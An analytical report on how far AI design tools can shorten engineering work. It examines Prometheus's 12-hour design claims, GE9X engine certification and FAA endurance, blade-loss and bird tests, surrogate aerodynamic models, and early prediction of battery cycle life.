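Prometheus is trying to automate much more of the process. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and Vik Bajaj, a physicist and former Google X executive, run the company. Their "artificial general engineer" would help human engineers take an idea through design and simulation to manufacture. Bezos gives the example of turning ten years' work for 100 engineers into one year's work for ten (Hoffman, 2026, *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*). The project would then take a tenth of the time and a hundredth of the labour.

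Prometheus disclosed a first funding round of $6.2 billion in November 2025 and a second of $12 billion in June 2026, which valued it at $41 billion. Those add up to $18.2 billion, but in November 2026 Bezos put the total at about $14.5 billion. The totals probably differ because the June figure includes some money from earlier arrangements, as 宇航猿 (2026) notes in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark. Prometheus had about 250 employees by November 2026, up from 150 in June.

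Prometheus's founders told Hoffman that some of the company's training data consists of test results from manufacturers they wouldn't name. In November, Bajaj said the company also generates training examples with its own simulators, which cover several kinds of physics at once. This reduces its need for other companies' confidential data. According to 宇航猿, Bezos advised companies with unique data not to share it.

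Bezos argues that language models are not enough because Newton, Einstein, Maxwell and three other great physicists, locked in a room together, would have little idea how to build a toaster oven. This is a good argument for learning from practical experience but a weaker one for learning from simulators, which contain equations the physicists already know. They would lack knowledge such as which heating elements last and how to bend sheet metal without cracking it, and most of that has to come from workshops and factories. The manufacturers' test results may therefore matter more to Prometheus than their share of the data suggests.

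### What did Prometheus finish in 12 hours?

Bezos and Bajaj made their most specific claims on 17 November 2026, at a Semafor conference in Menlo Park. According to 宇航猿, the system can now design an analog chip, a radio or a valve in 12 hours, which used to take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO* (Faisal, 2026) reports instead that the system completes simulations for such designs in 12 hours. The difference may be a translation error, because the Chinese word for "analog" also means "simulate".

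Both accounts are second-hand, and neither mentions a manufactured or tested object. They most likely describe a design that the system finished on a computer, including the simulations needed to check it. That would make the task roughly 365 to 550 times faster.

The two accounts leave out important details: how long people spent preparing the requirements, how many attempts failed, and whether the designs were as good as the engineers' own. An outside team could settle most of this by giving Prometheus a new requirement, building the resulting design and measuring it.

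The founders also described an experiment in which an engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter asked the system, in a single prompt, to redesign it. The system compared a four-rotor drone, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter with two rotors on the same axis, and chose the helicopter, which is very similar to the one NASA flew. It calculated the width of the blades for the thin Martian air, wrote its own list of requirements and asked the engineer questions where the request was unclear.

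It's impressive that one prompt could start all this, but the choice of layout is weak evidence of design skill. NASA's Mars helicopter is famous, so a model could have reproduced its layout from training data. The blade calculations would be better evidence if Prometheus published them, because Mars's thin air is a hard case for surrogate models trained on ordinary flight.

Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, has privately tried Prometheus's tools on two projects. The accounts of the talk give no results from either. Blue Origin is not an independent customer, so a repeat order from an unrelated manufacturer would be more convincing. Prometheus has not given a date for a public product.

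### Why chips and radios are easier to design by computer

The chips and radios are the most believable part of the 12-hour claim, because engineers can check most of their behaviour by computer before anyone makes them. The design of a digital chip starts as code, and designers test it much as programmers test software. Analog chips are harder because they handle smoothly varying voltages, such as the signal from a microphone. Even so, a circuit simulator only has to calculate the voltages and currents at the connections between components, which is usually far less work than calculating fluid flow in millions of grid cells.

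These simulations also depend on physical measurements, but the chip factory has already made them. It measures how its transistors, resistors and capacitors behave, then gives customers the resulting formulas, along with rules for what it can manufacture. Every chip designed for that factory's process reuses the same measurements. By contrast, a valve designer who switches to a new rubber usually has to pay for new wear tests.

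Suppose a chip needs a filter that lets through signals below about 100 kilohertz. For the simplest filter, the cutoff frequency is

f = 1 / (2πRC)

where R is the resistance and C is the capacitance. A resistor of 1,000 ohms and a capacitor of 1.59 nanofarads give 100 kilohertz. If the factory's resistors can be off by 15% and its capacitors by 10%, the real cutoff could be anywhere from 79 to 131 kilohertz. A computer can work this out in well under a second. If the range is too wide, an agent can add a circuit that adjusts the filter after manufacture, then check again. This is much more like running a test suite than like testing a valve.

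Radios add electromagnetic fields, which take more computing to simulate, but the equations for them are accurate and don't need approximations like the turbulence formulas in CFD. Designing radios is difficult because several effects happen at once. Bajaj's example was the radio module in a phone, whose designers have to deal with heat and mechanical stress as well as the signal.

Chips fall between software and most physical products. Checking a chip design is quick, but manufacturing is slow. A mistake the checks miss can mean paying for another production run and waiting months for it, so chip companies have a strong reason to simulate thoroughly.

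There is little public evidence about how well AI agents do electronics design. In Gao and colleagues' tests, 73% of the runs on design-improvement tasks scored zero. Most of the partial marks came from two kinds of task, one of which was circuit-board layout. That fits the idea that electronics suits AI agents, but laying out a board is much simpler than designing an analog chip.

The valve is the least convincing of the three examples. A system could plausibly choose the valve's shape and simulate the flow through it in 12 hours, but the seal would still need a wear test.

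### Is there such a thing as a general engineer?

According to 宇航猿, an early Prometheus researcher who spoke anonymously doubts the whole idea, saying that engineering is dauntingly broad and that there is no such thing as a general engineer. Engineers specialise in engines, circuits or chemical plants, and skill in one field transfers only partly to the others.

The founders came closest to replying in the June interview with CNBC, when asked whether they would have to concentrate on a few manufacturing processes. Bezos said they could prioritise to some degree, but that any complex object depends on a surprising number of processes. A tool that handled only one of them could not finish a phone. Bajaj also described the artificial general engineer as "really a set of tools", which is a more modest aim than the name suggests.

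Physics surrogate models trained on one kind of product have so far done badly on very different ones. AI agents also perform unevenly across tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 45.1 on Gao and colleagues' mechanical drawing tasks, but no model scored above 12.5 on machining.

However, a general engineer could be an agent that uses many physics models instead of a single one. It could read the requirement, choose a specialised surrogate or solver for each part of the job, and combine the results. Some agents did better when they could choose their own software, which is an early sign that this might work. The weak point would be the handoffs between tools, where agents now make many of their mistakes.

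Accelerated Understanding took a different approach with the model it unveiled in August 2026. The model can take in and produce more information than a single computer might be able to handle, which could be useful for the most detailed simulations. The company's two founders had walked away from a chance to lead Prometheus, according to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026).

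PhysicsX puts more emphasis on correcting its surrogate models with a few experimental results. Periodic Labs plans to go further by producing its own physical data, using AI and robotic laboratories to search for new materials. It raised $300 million in its first round, some of it from Jeff Bezos.

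## What sets the pace in aerospace?

Makers of passenger aircraft spend years on design, then more years showing that the product is safe and lasts long enough. The GE9X jet engine is a useful example because most of its development dates are public. GE Aviation, now GE Aerospace, developed it for the 777X, Boeing's new long-distance airliner. The company announced its first studies in February 2012, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the engine in September 2020. As of December 2026, no airline was flying passengers with it.

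### How long each stage of the GE9X took

The milestones in this table come from Aviation Week's *The GE9X Timeline* (2021).

| Period | Length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 to March 2013 | 13 months | Early studies, until Boeing chose the engine |
| March 2013 to March 2016 | 36 months | Detailed design, tests of parts, and building the first complete engine |
| March 2016 to May 2017 | 14 months | First runs of complete engines |
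| May 2017 to September 2020 | 40 months | Certification programme, including flights under the wing of a Boeing 747 |
| September 2020 to December 2026 | 75 months so far | Further durability tests, early production, and waiting for the 777X |

The stages overlapped. In October 2016, seven months after the first complete engine ran, GE was still testing ceramic composite parts. It fitted them in an older type of engine and ran that engine with dust and debris for 1,800 cycles, each roughly one simulated flight from start to shutdown. GE also began production early, delivering the first engine fit for flight to Boeing eleven months before certification.

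The FAA certified the engine 90 months after Boeing chose it. GE took the first 36 months, or 40% of that time, to get a complete engine running. It spent the other 54 months mainly finding out how the engine behaved and fixing its faults. AI design tools would mostly speed up the first part, though a better first design could also leave fewer faults to fix later.

### Engines ran for only a small part of the testing

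Eight GE9X test engines completed just under 5,000 hours and 8,000 cycles for certification, according to AINonline's *GE9X Gains FAA Certification* (2020). (GE Aviation's announcement, *GE9X Engine Achieves FAA Certification* (2020), gives the number of engines as nine.) Eight engines running day and night would finish 5,000 hours in 26 days, but the certification programme lasted about 1,200 days. GE presumably spent most of the remaining time building test engines, fitting sensors, taking engines apart, studying the results and correcting faults.

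Dealing with a single fault can take longer than all of an engine's test running. In 2019, GE discovered that some of the stators, the fixed blades in the GE9X's high-pressure compressor, were not durable enough. The problem held up certification tests for several months, according to Aviation Week's *GE9X Engine For Boeing 777X Earns FAA Certification*, although GE had a redesign ready in time for the 777X's first flight in January 2020.

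In February 2026, more than five years after the engine was certified, GE disclosed that it was investigating another durability fault, this one in the mid-seal, which connects the front and rear sections of the engine. It had found the cause by April and began shipping engines with a redesigned seal in the third quarter. The new seal still needed its own FAA certification, which GE expected within a few months, according to a September 2026 Reuters report on KSL, *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. AI could plausibly have helped GE find the cause and redesign the seal faster, but it would have had more trouble shortening the tests that show whether the new seal lasts, for the same reason that it can't speed up the wear test on a valve.

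GE also planned 3,000 more cycles to support approval for ETOPS, the long flights twin-engine airliners make far from any airport. At the certification tests' average of 37.5 minutes per cycle, those 3,000 cycles would take one engine 78 days of continuous running.

The engine can't enter service until the aircraft is certified too. In September 2020, Boeing expected to certify the 777X in 2022. Less than a year later, the first delivery had slipped to late 2023, and by September 2026 the plan was to enter service in 2027. GE said then that the seal would not change that plan. But the German article *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* reports that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has announced further delays because the GE9X still lacks an approval. This is presumably one of the newer approvals, since the basic engine was certified in 2020. In November 2026, Aviation Week's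 *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* also reported that the aircraft's certification was heading for another delay.

### The 150-hour endurance test

US rules require many tests of a new engine. Section 33.87 covers endurance. An airliner engine must run for at least 150 hours, made up of a six-hour sequence repeated 25 times. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US regulations, gives the steps:

1. One hour alternating between five minutes at take-off thrust and five minutes at idle.
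2. Half an hour at take-off thrust in ten of the sequences, and at the highest thrust allowed for continuous use in the other fifteen.
3. An hour and a half at that continuous maximum.
4. Two and a half hours stepping through at least 15 speeds between the continuous maximum and idle.
5. Half an hour of sudden changes, in which the operator takes the engine from idle to take-off thrust six times, normally moving the lever in a second or less.

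This adds up to 18.75 hours at take-off thrust. If a flight uses take-off thrust for five minutes, that equals 225 take-offs, while an airline expects an engine to make thousands. The test makes up for its short length with harsh conditions. During the two hours of high thrust in steps 2 and 3, the gas and oil must be as hot as the engine's limits allow.

The engine must also start 100 times, including 25 starts after at least two hours idle. A team that ran the test without a break could still finish in just over eight days. Mechanics then take the engine completely apart. The inspection rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 33.91 Engine system and component tests* (2012) requires that every part still match the approved design and be fit to go back into an engine.

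The endurance test is a good way to find problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a seal that rubs in an unexpected place. But it doesn't find every problem, as the GE9X's mid-seal shows.

Changing such a test takes a long time. In December 2017, an FAA advisory committee accepted a report on an alternative to the 150-hour test, and in June 2021 it accepted a revised version, according to ARAC's *Engine Harmonization Working Group* (2021). The rules, as CustomsMobile checked them in February 2026, still require 25 six-hour sequences, as did the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 33.85 Calibration tests* (2010). The FAA may allow alternatives in individual cases, but rewriting a rule to let AI predictions replace a test could well take as long as developing an engine.

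### Losing a blade

CustomsMobile's *§ 33.94* requires engine manufacturers to break off a blade on purpose, usually near its root, while the engine is spinning at its highest permitted speed. The engine must contain the damage without catching fire, and its mountings must hold for at least 15 seconds, unless the damage makes the engine shut itself down first. One test covers the most critical fan or compressor blade, and another covers the most critical turbine blade.

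The broken blade is only part of the danger. The remaining blades no longer balance, and they pull the shaft sideways with a force of

F = m × r × ω²

where m is the mass of the lost blade, r is the distance from the shaft to the blade's centre of mass, and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. Suppose a 15-kilogram blade with its centre of mass one metre from the shaft breaks off at 2,400 revolutions a minute. ω is then 251, and the force is about 950 kilonewtons, equal to the weight of 97 tonnes. Its direction turns with the shaft, so it shakes the engine 40 times a second.

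The formula is exact, but it doesn't cover what the test shows: whether the casing tears, what the broken blade hits next, and whether a fuel pipe splits.

### Firing birds into an engine

The eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, sets out the bird tests in *§ 33.76 Bird ingestion*. The weight of the birds depends on the size of the engine's inlet. The table shows the main tests for the largest engines, those with an inlet of at least 4.5 square metres.

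| Test | Birds | Speed | What the engine must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single large bird | One of 3.65 kg | 200 knots | Avoid the hazardous failures that the rules list |
| Medium flock | Four of 1.15 kg within about a second | The most damaging speed in normal low-altitude flight | Lose no more than a quarter of its thrust and run for 20 minutes |
| Bird from a flock of large birds | One of 2.5 kg | 200 knots | Give at least half its take-off thrust, then run through a 20-minute schedule |
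| Bird into the core during climb | One of 1.15 kg | 261 knots | Be able to give at least half its take-off thrust, then run through a 20-minute schedule |

To pass the first test, an engine only has to fail safely. The other tests check whether a damaged engine could still get an aircraft back to the airport, so they last 20 minutes and include thrust changes like those a pilot would make.

The FAA added the last test in *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023). During climb, the fan turns more slowly than at take-off and the aircraft flies faster, so more of the bird can get past the fan and into the core, where the engine compresses air and burns fuel. Better simulation has not simply led to fewer tests, since the FAA was still adding them in 2023.

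### Which tests could a calculation replace?

Certification by analysis means showing by calculation that a product meets a rule, without testing the complete product. US engine rules already allow some of it.

The clearest case is blade loss. A manufacturer may replace one of the two engine tests with an analysis, but must still run the one that would unbalance the engine more. According to RisingUp, another site that reprints the rules, the analysis must be based on rig tests, component tests or experience in service.

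In bird-strike testing, calculation mostly helps manufacturers choose the test. Before the medium-flock test, the manufacturer has to work out which bird speed, point of impact and fan speed would do the most damage, using analysis, tests of parts, or both. If a validated analysis shows that no part of the bird would reach the core during climb, the manufacturer runs a different core test, one that simulates a landing approach. A manufacturer can also skip the single large bird test by showing that losing a blade is the harsher test, but this relies on the result of the blade-loss test.

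The vibration rule is the most flexible of the engine test rules that CustomsMobile reprints. It requires "an appropriate combination of experience, analysis, and component test". The manufacturer must show that the stresses stay below what the material can endure, after allowing for permitted differences between batches.

In all these cases, the FAA accepts a calculation because earlier measurements support it. This makes certification by analysis easiest for an engine that closely resembles an older one, since the older one has years of test results and service records. Surrogate models also work best on familiar designs. Radically new engines would benefit most from quick certification, but there is the least evidence to support calculations about them.

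Bird-strike and blade-loss tests are the better candidates for further replacement by simulation. Both begin with an impact that lasts a fraction of a second, and engineers can measure how a blade's material behaves in such an impact by testing small samples. Manufacturers also have films and sensor readings from earlier tests to check a simulation against. It is harder to predict whether an engine will keep three-quarters of its thrust afterwards, because engineers have to simulate the air flowing past bent blades, where it may well break away from the surface.

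The endurance test is the worst candidate for replacement by simulation. A simulation can predict temperatures and stresses over 150 hours, but it can't include a form of wear that nobody knows about. Both GE9X faults described above were durability faults, and GE had excellent simulation software.

A surrogate could still be useful in certification without replacing any test. It could try thousands of combinations of bird speed and point of impact and pick the worst few for engineers to check with a conventional solver. The physical test would then determine whether the design passes. The surrogate's errors would do little harm as long as the cases it picked included the worst one.

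Replacing more tests might save less time than expected. The bird tests last 20 minutes each, and the blade test can be over in 15 seconds. Preparing an engine for each test and redesigning it after a failure take longer. A manufacturer that stopped testing would save the preparation time but risk finding faults later, when they take longer to fix.

### Aircraft at landing speed

Makers of whole aircraft rely on simulation more than they used to. Ashton and colleagues, citing NASA's 2014 CFD Vision 2030 study and a 2025 workshop summary, write that simulation has become established for designing aircraft in cruise, but that engineers still rely on wind-tunnel tests for take-off and landing.

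HiLiftAeroML, the dataset by Ashton and colleagues, is the best public attempt to fill this gap. The other open aircraft datasets that they list all use the RANS method, which takes less computing, and none covers a wing with its slats and flaps extended. They checked their simulations of one landing layout against wind-tunnel measurements at three angles to the oncoming air. The lift was about right on the first, coarse mesh, but the drag and the aircraft's tendency to pitch up or down became accurate only after the software had refined the mesh where the flow required more detail. They warn that checking one layout doesn't establish the accuracy of the rest.

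Ashton and colleagues then trained surrogates on the simulations. The table shows the results for GeoTransolver, usually the better of the two networks they tried. A lift score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse.

| What the network had to predict | Error in surface pressure | Error in air velocity | Lift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 4.5% | 7.2% | 0.99 |
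| New slat and flap settings | 4.8% | 7.6% | 0.99 |
| Slats and flaps at larger angles than in training | 4.6% | 6.8% | 0.99 |
| New settings, aircraft at 12 degrees to the air | 3.0% | 7.5% | 0.99 |
| New settings, aircraft at 22 degrees | 11.7% | 17.8% | 0.90 |
| Steeper aircraft angles than in training | 49% | 42% | −2.9 |
| Stalled flow, kept out of training | 40% | 39% | −0.1 |

The network was almost as accurate for slat and flap positions outside its training range as for familiar ones. But it failed when the aircraft flew at a steeper angle than in training, because the wing began to stall: the air broke away from it and lift stopped rising as it should. Even a network trained at 22 degrees had about four times the pressure error at that angle as a network trained and tested at 12 degrees.

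An engineer could therefore use such a model to choose among flap settings for the gentle part of an approach. Using it to estimate the lowest speed at which the aircraft can fly would be much less safe, because that speed depends on stall.

More training data reduces the error in predicted pressure, but generating it takes a lot of computing. The error was 42% with 35 training cases, 13% with 210 and 4.5% with 1,260. At the dataset's average computing time per case, the last 1,050 cases would take about 490,000 GPU-hours. All the cases describe one type of aircraft, so another manufacturer would probably need many new simulations for its own wing.

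The simulations also use wind-tunnel conditions, with a Reynolds number of 1.6 million. The full-size reference wing averages about 7 metres from front to back, and at a fifth of the speed of sound near sea level its Reynolds number would be about 33 million, some 20 times higher. Air can break away from a surface at a different point when the Reynolds number is that much higher. Engineers know how to correct small-scale wind-tunnel results for this, but a surrogate trained only at small scale has no flight data to learn the correction from.

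### Why can't airliners develop as fast as rockets?

Some people in the industry expect AI to shorten aerospace programmes a great deal. GovExec's *The right roadmap to defense innovation in space*, an opinion piece by a researcher who has worked on physics models for more than a decade, reports that simulations now take about a second instead of six to eight hours, with little loss of accuracy. That makes the task more than 20,000 times faster. The researcher expects engineers to try thousands of ideas instead of a handful, and to drop the bad ones early. As a sign of what is possible, the article cites Chinese electric-car companies that have halved their development times.

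Trying more ideas early is an advantage. A more durable stator in the first GE9X, for example, would have saved several months in 2019. But the GovExec article concedes that there will never be enough real-world data to cover every relevant scenario, and it argues for building physical laws into the models for that reason. Those laws would help more with modeling airflow than with modeling a worn seal.

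Rockets are better evidence than cars that physical engineering can move quickly, because developing a rocket engine is about as close as aerospace gets to the way programmers work. A company can fire an early engine on a test stand with nobody nearby, learn from the test even if the engine explodes, and fire a changed version soon afterwards. Software can generate the shape of a small engine from a list of requirements, with cooling channels too intricate to machine, and a metal printer can make the engine with few joints.

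This works for rocket engines partly because the parts that are easiest to generate and print, the combustion chamber and nozzle, don't move. A short firing is then enough to check the main things, such as whether the fuel burns steadily and whether the cooling keeps the metal from melting. A jet engine, by contrast, has thousands of blades and other parts that have to spin, rub, heat up and cool down for years.

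Rocket engines run for far less time than airliner engines. If a rocket engine burns for five minutes per flight, the 5,000 hours that the GE9X ran for certification equal the burn time of 60,000 flights. A cargo rocket also carries no people, so its maker can accept a failure rate that no airline could. Blue Origin, which has tried Prometheus's design tools, could therefore use a computer-designed part in a rocket much sooner than GE could use one in an airliner.

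Jet engine makers can also test early, as rocket makers do. GE ran its new ceramic parts in an older engine instead of waiting for complete GE9X engines to accumulate the cycles. The rules also let a manufacturer skip the complete-engine test with the 2.5-kilogram bird if it fires the 3.65-kilogram bird at part of an engine, then installs the damaged parts in a complete one for the 20-minute run. If AI made such parts quicker to design and print, a company could break several versions before settling on the final engine. The law already allows this, because only the version the company wants to sell needs FAA approval.

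## What sets the pace in batteries?

A car battery, like a jet engine, has to last for years, and much of its development time is spent testing whether it will. But a battery cell is small and cheap compared with an engine, so a laboratory can test dozens at once. Researchers have also learned to predict how long a cell will last from its first few days of testing. In one experiment, such predictions cut a search from an estimated 560 days to 16.

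### From a computed material to a car

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes through a liquid called the electrolyte. A new kind of cell often starts with a new material for one of these three parts. Companies rarely publish how long each later stage takes, so the times in this table are rough estimates for a single attempt that goes well.

| Stage | What happens | Rough time |
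|---|---|---|
| Computed candidate | Software predicts a compound that should be stable and work well with lithium | Hours to days |
| Synthesis | Chemists or robots mix and heat powders, then use X-rays to check what they made | Days to weeks |
| Coin cell | Researchers test a little of the material in a cell the size of a coin | Weeks to months |
| Large cell | Engineers build cells big enough for a car and test how long they last | Three months to a year |
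| Pilot line | A small factory line makes thousands of cells on production machines | About a year |
| Vehicle qualification | A carmaker tests whole battery packs for life, crashes, fire and cold | One to three years |

That adds up to about two and a half to six years, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. In *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an AI method on cells that the battery industry had spent five years developing and validating.

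Computers already produce far more candidate materials than anyone can make. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind has predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, while the main database of known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries. Many of the candidates may be hard to make. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven leading AI models searched for new insulating materials for computer chips. They found between 1.3 and 4 new materials per run by calculation, but only one model found a material with a plausible way to make it. Battery materials could turn out differently, but producing candidates faster would probably save little time.

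### How long does one life test take?

A cell's cycle life is the number of times it can charge and discharge before its capacity falls below a set level, usually 80 or 90% of what it was when new. The wait for a result is simple to work out:

waiting time = number of cycles × time per cycle

A test of 1,000 two-hour cycles takes 83 days. With six-hour cycles, which are closer to how people use a car, it takes 250 days. Charging faster shortens the test but damages the cell in ways that slower charging would not, so the result may not apply to ordinary drivers. As with the valve rigs, testing more cells at once doesn't shorten the wait.

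Even the 250-day test is much quicker than real use. If a car goes 400 km on a charge, 1,000 cycles represent 400,000 km, or about 27 years of driving at 15,000 km a year. But a car is parked for most of that time, and its battery ages then too. An 83-day test covers the same distance but includes less than three months of the ageing that happens even when a battery isn't in use.

### Why can't heat speed up ageing in storage?

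A stored cell loses capacity mainly because the electrolyte slowly reacts with the negative electrode and uses up lithium. Heat makes chemical reactions faster, so the obvious shortcut is to store the cell somewhere hot. The usual formula for how much faster a reaction goes is

speed-up = exp[(E ÷ R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where T₁ and T₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvin, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin), and E is the reaction's activation energy, which measures how sensitive it is to temperature.

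But a cell ages through several reactions, each with its own activation energy, E. Suppose one has an activation energy of 50 kilojoules per mole and another has 80. Going from 25°C to 60°C makes the first about 8 times faster and the second about 30 times faster. Four months in the oven is then equivalent to ten years of the second reaction but less than three years of the first. If the first reaction is the one that wears out cells in real cars, an engineer who treats the test as ten years of storage will badly overestimate the cell's life.

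A chemical change that dominates a battery cell's ageing at high temperatures may matter much less at low ones, as University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026) explains. Some damage gets worse in the cold, so a hot test could miss it completely. One example is lithium plating, in which lithium builds up as metal on the negative electrode instead of moving into it. Engineers can test at several temperatures and fit a separate curve to each ageing process, but they still need some long tests at ordinary temperatures to check the curves.

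### Predicting life from the first 100 cycles

For cycling, researchers found a better shortcut than heat. In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019), Severson, Attia and colleagues ran 124 small cells of one commercial model until they wore out, using 72 different fast-charging patterns. The cells lasted from 150 to 2,300 cycles.

Capacity alone gave almost no early warning. After 100 cycles, 81% of the cells held slightly more charge than at the start, and a cell's capacity at the second cycle had almost no correlation with its life. So Severson and colleagues looked at how the voltage fell as each cell discharged. For every voltage V, they recorded Q(V), the charge the cell had delivered by the time it reached that voltage. They then subtracted the curve for cycle 10 from the curve for cycle 100 and measured how unevenly the two differed:

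log(cycle life) = a + b × log(variance of [Q₁₀₀(V) − Q₁₀(V)])

The numbers a and b come from fitting the formula to cells whose lifetimes are known. If the whole curve hardly changes, the variance is small and the cell will probably last a long time.

This probably works because the negative electrode in these cells starts out larger than it needs to be. Losing some of it changes the voltage curve hundreds of cycles before it reduces the capacity. Eventually the electrode becomes too small to take in all the lithium, plating begins, and the capacity falls quickly.

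Using only this number, the model had an average error of about 11% on 40 cells that the team tested after finishing it. Guessing the average life for every cell gave an error of 36%. Severson and colleagues' best published models used more measurements and had an error of 9.1% after 100 cycles. Another model sorted cells into long-lived and short-lived groups after only five cycles, with an error of 4.9%. But the study tested only one model of cell, at one temperature, so it couldn't show whether the method would work on a different kind of battery.

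### Searching 224 ways to charge a battery

The same group then used early prediction to speed up a search for a way to charge a cell from empty to 80% in ten minutes with as little damage as possible (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020, *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*). The 224 candidate charging patterns differed in how much current the cell received at each stage. Running one cell to failure took about 40 days, and the equipment could hold 48 cells. Testing every pattern three times would have taken 672 tests in 14 rounds, or 560 days.

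Instead, they stopped each test after 100 cycles, which took four days, and predicted the cell's life. A program used the predictions to choose the next 48 tests, favouring patterns that looked good and some whose results were still uncertain. After four rounds and 16 days, the team had found a group of good patterns without testing 117 of the 224.

The search was 35 times faster than testing everything. Most of the gain came from prediction, which allowed each round to stop early and take a tenth of the time. Choosing the tests well cut the number of rounds by a factor of 3.5.

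The 16 days don't include the time researchers had already spent running 41 cells to failure for the prediction model, or the time they spent testing another 45 cells to check the results. Each set would fit in one 40-day round, so a team starting from nothing would need roughly 96 days, which is still almost six times faster than 560 days.

In the check, the predicted ranking of nine charging patterns was close to the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best patterns surprised the researchers by keeping the current almost constant, since most battery experts recommended starting with a high current and reducing it as the cell fills, to avoid plating. The predicted lives were somewhat off, probably because the cells had aged in storage for different lengths of time, which affected the results even though the fast-charging experiment took only 16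 days.

### Can old cells predict the life of new ones?

A prediction model is most useful for a new design, but nobody has yet run cells of that design to failure to provide training data. Zhang and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a method called Discovery Learning. They trained it only on public data from small cylindrical cells and tested it on 123 large, flat pouch cells from Farasis Energy. Farasis, a battery company, paid for the research and employs three of the authors. The pouch cells held 20 to 75 times as much charge as the cylindrical ones. Some had silicon in the negative electrode or a very high share of nickel in the positive one, both of which manufacturers want for future cars.

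The method has three steps.

1. A program picks which combinations of cell type and test conditions to try, and technicians run those cells for the equivalent of 50 full cycles.
2. Another program adjusts a physics simulation of a cell until it matches the measurements. This gives estimates of 14 physical properties, such as how easily lithium moves through each electrode, and of how much each one changed over the 50 cycles.
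3. A model trained on the old cells uses those 28 numbers and the test conditions to predict the life of each new cell. The first program then uses these predictions to estimate the lives of the combinations that nobody tried.

The second step lets data from one kind of cell help with another. A small cylindrical cell and a large pouch cell produce different voltage curves, but lithium moves through an electrode in both.

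When technicians ran all the cells for 50 cycles, the average error for individual cells was 9.1%. Severson and colleagues reported the same error, but they used twice as many cycles and much more familiar cells. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues counted a cell as worn out at 90% of its original capacity instead of 80%. Most of the Farasis cells lost capacity increasingly fast as they aged, so predicting when they reach 80% may well be harder.

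Zhang and colleagues then sorted the cells into 37 groups by type and test conditions and ran only 26 of them, which contained 51% of the cells. The average error in predicting a group's life was 7.2%. For the 11 groups they didn't run, it was 7.4%, although some of those predictions were far off.

The result seems to fall short of predicting a battery's life before anyone builds it, which is how the paper describes it. The program spread its choices across the cell types and estimated the missing groups using only test conditions such as temperature and current. Most of the 11 groups were therefore probably familiar cells under new conditions. The eight cell types also include different production batches of the same cell.

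The time saved also depends on how many cells a laboratory can test at once. Zhang and colleagues estimate that full testing would take 1,333 days and their method 33. Those totals match a laboratory that can test 16 cells at a time with four-hour cycles, running eight rounds of 1,000 cycles for full testing and four rounds of 50 cycles for their method. A company that could test all 123 cells at once would wait 167 days for the full tests and about eight for the short ones. It would still get its answer 20 times sooner, but it would save about five months instead of three and a half years.

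For new chemistries, the results are encouraging as long as the new cell is still lithium-ion and ages in ways the old data covers. A sodium battery, or one with a solid electrolyte, would probably need a different physics simulation and some new cells run to failure. Discovery Learning, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is among the strongest results so far. But Che, Schaeffer and colleagues still call reliable prediction of cycle life a central challenge in *Battery aging assessment* (2026).

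With an error of 7%, a team can reject a bad design but can't reliably choose between two good ones whose lives differ by 5%. The team would still want to test the final design for its full life.

Suppose a team needs five rounds of improvement, and each round takes 30 days to build new cells, followed by a test of 1,000 two-hour cycles. With full tests, the project takes 567 days. With 50-cycle tests in every round and one full test at the end, it takes 254 days. Cutting each round's test to a twentieth of its length makes the whole project 2.2 times faster, and building the cells then takes more time than testing them.

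### How much time do self-driving laboratories save?

Robots could shorten the building stage. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many experiments such laboratories save. Its main measure was the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a standard method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the software needs. Across the studies it reviewed, the median was 6 and the range was 1.3 to 100.

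In most cases, the standard method was picking experiments at random, which few chemists would do. In one comparison, human experts took 13 or 14 tries to find the best temperature for making a material and the software took ten, a speedup of 1.3 times. That problem had only one setting to adjust, and software tends to have a bigger advantage when there are many. In another study, 50 chemists tried to improve a reaction with ten settings. The chemists were ahead after five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software had overtaken them on average. It went on to find the best recipe, which none of the chemists found.

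For battery cycle life, one study found that software sped up the search by a factor of 2 or 5 compared with random search, depending on the software's search rule. Those figures come from replaying old experiments on a computer. Only seven of the 33 speedup factors in the review came from laboratories that physically ran both the software-guided and random searches.

The acceleration factor counts experiments, not how long each one takes. Robots add a separate gain by working all night. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots in the A-Lab mix powders, bake them, scan them with X-rays and, for battery materials, measure how well lithium or other ions move through them. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the A-Lab now works at about 100 times the pace of a human researcher. When a rack jams or a powder runs out,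 the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, sometimes in the middle of the night.

Making and screening powders 100 times faster is very useful for finding candidates, but it speeds up only the second stage of the table and perhaps part of the third. If synthesis takes two weeks of a four-year programme, the car is ready about two weeks sooner, unless one of the extra candidates performs much better or fails less often later on.

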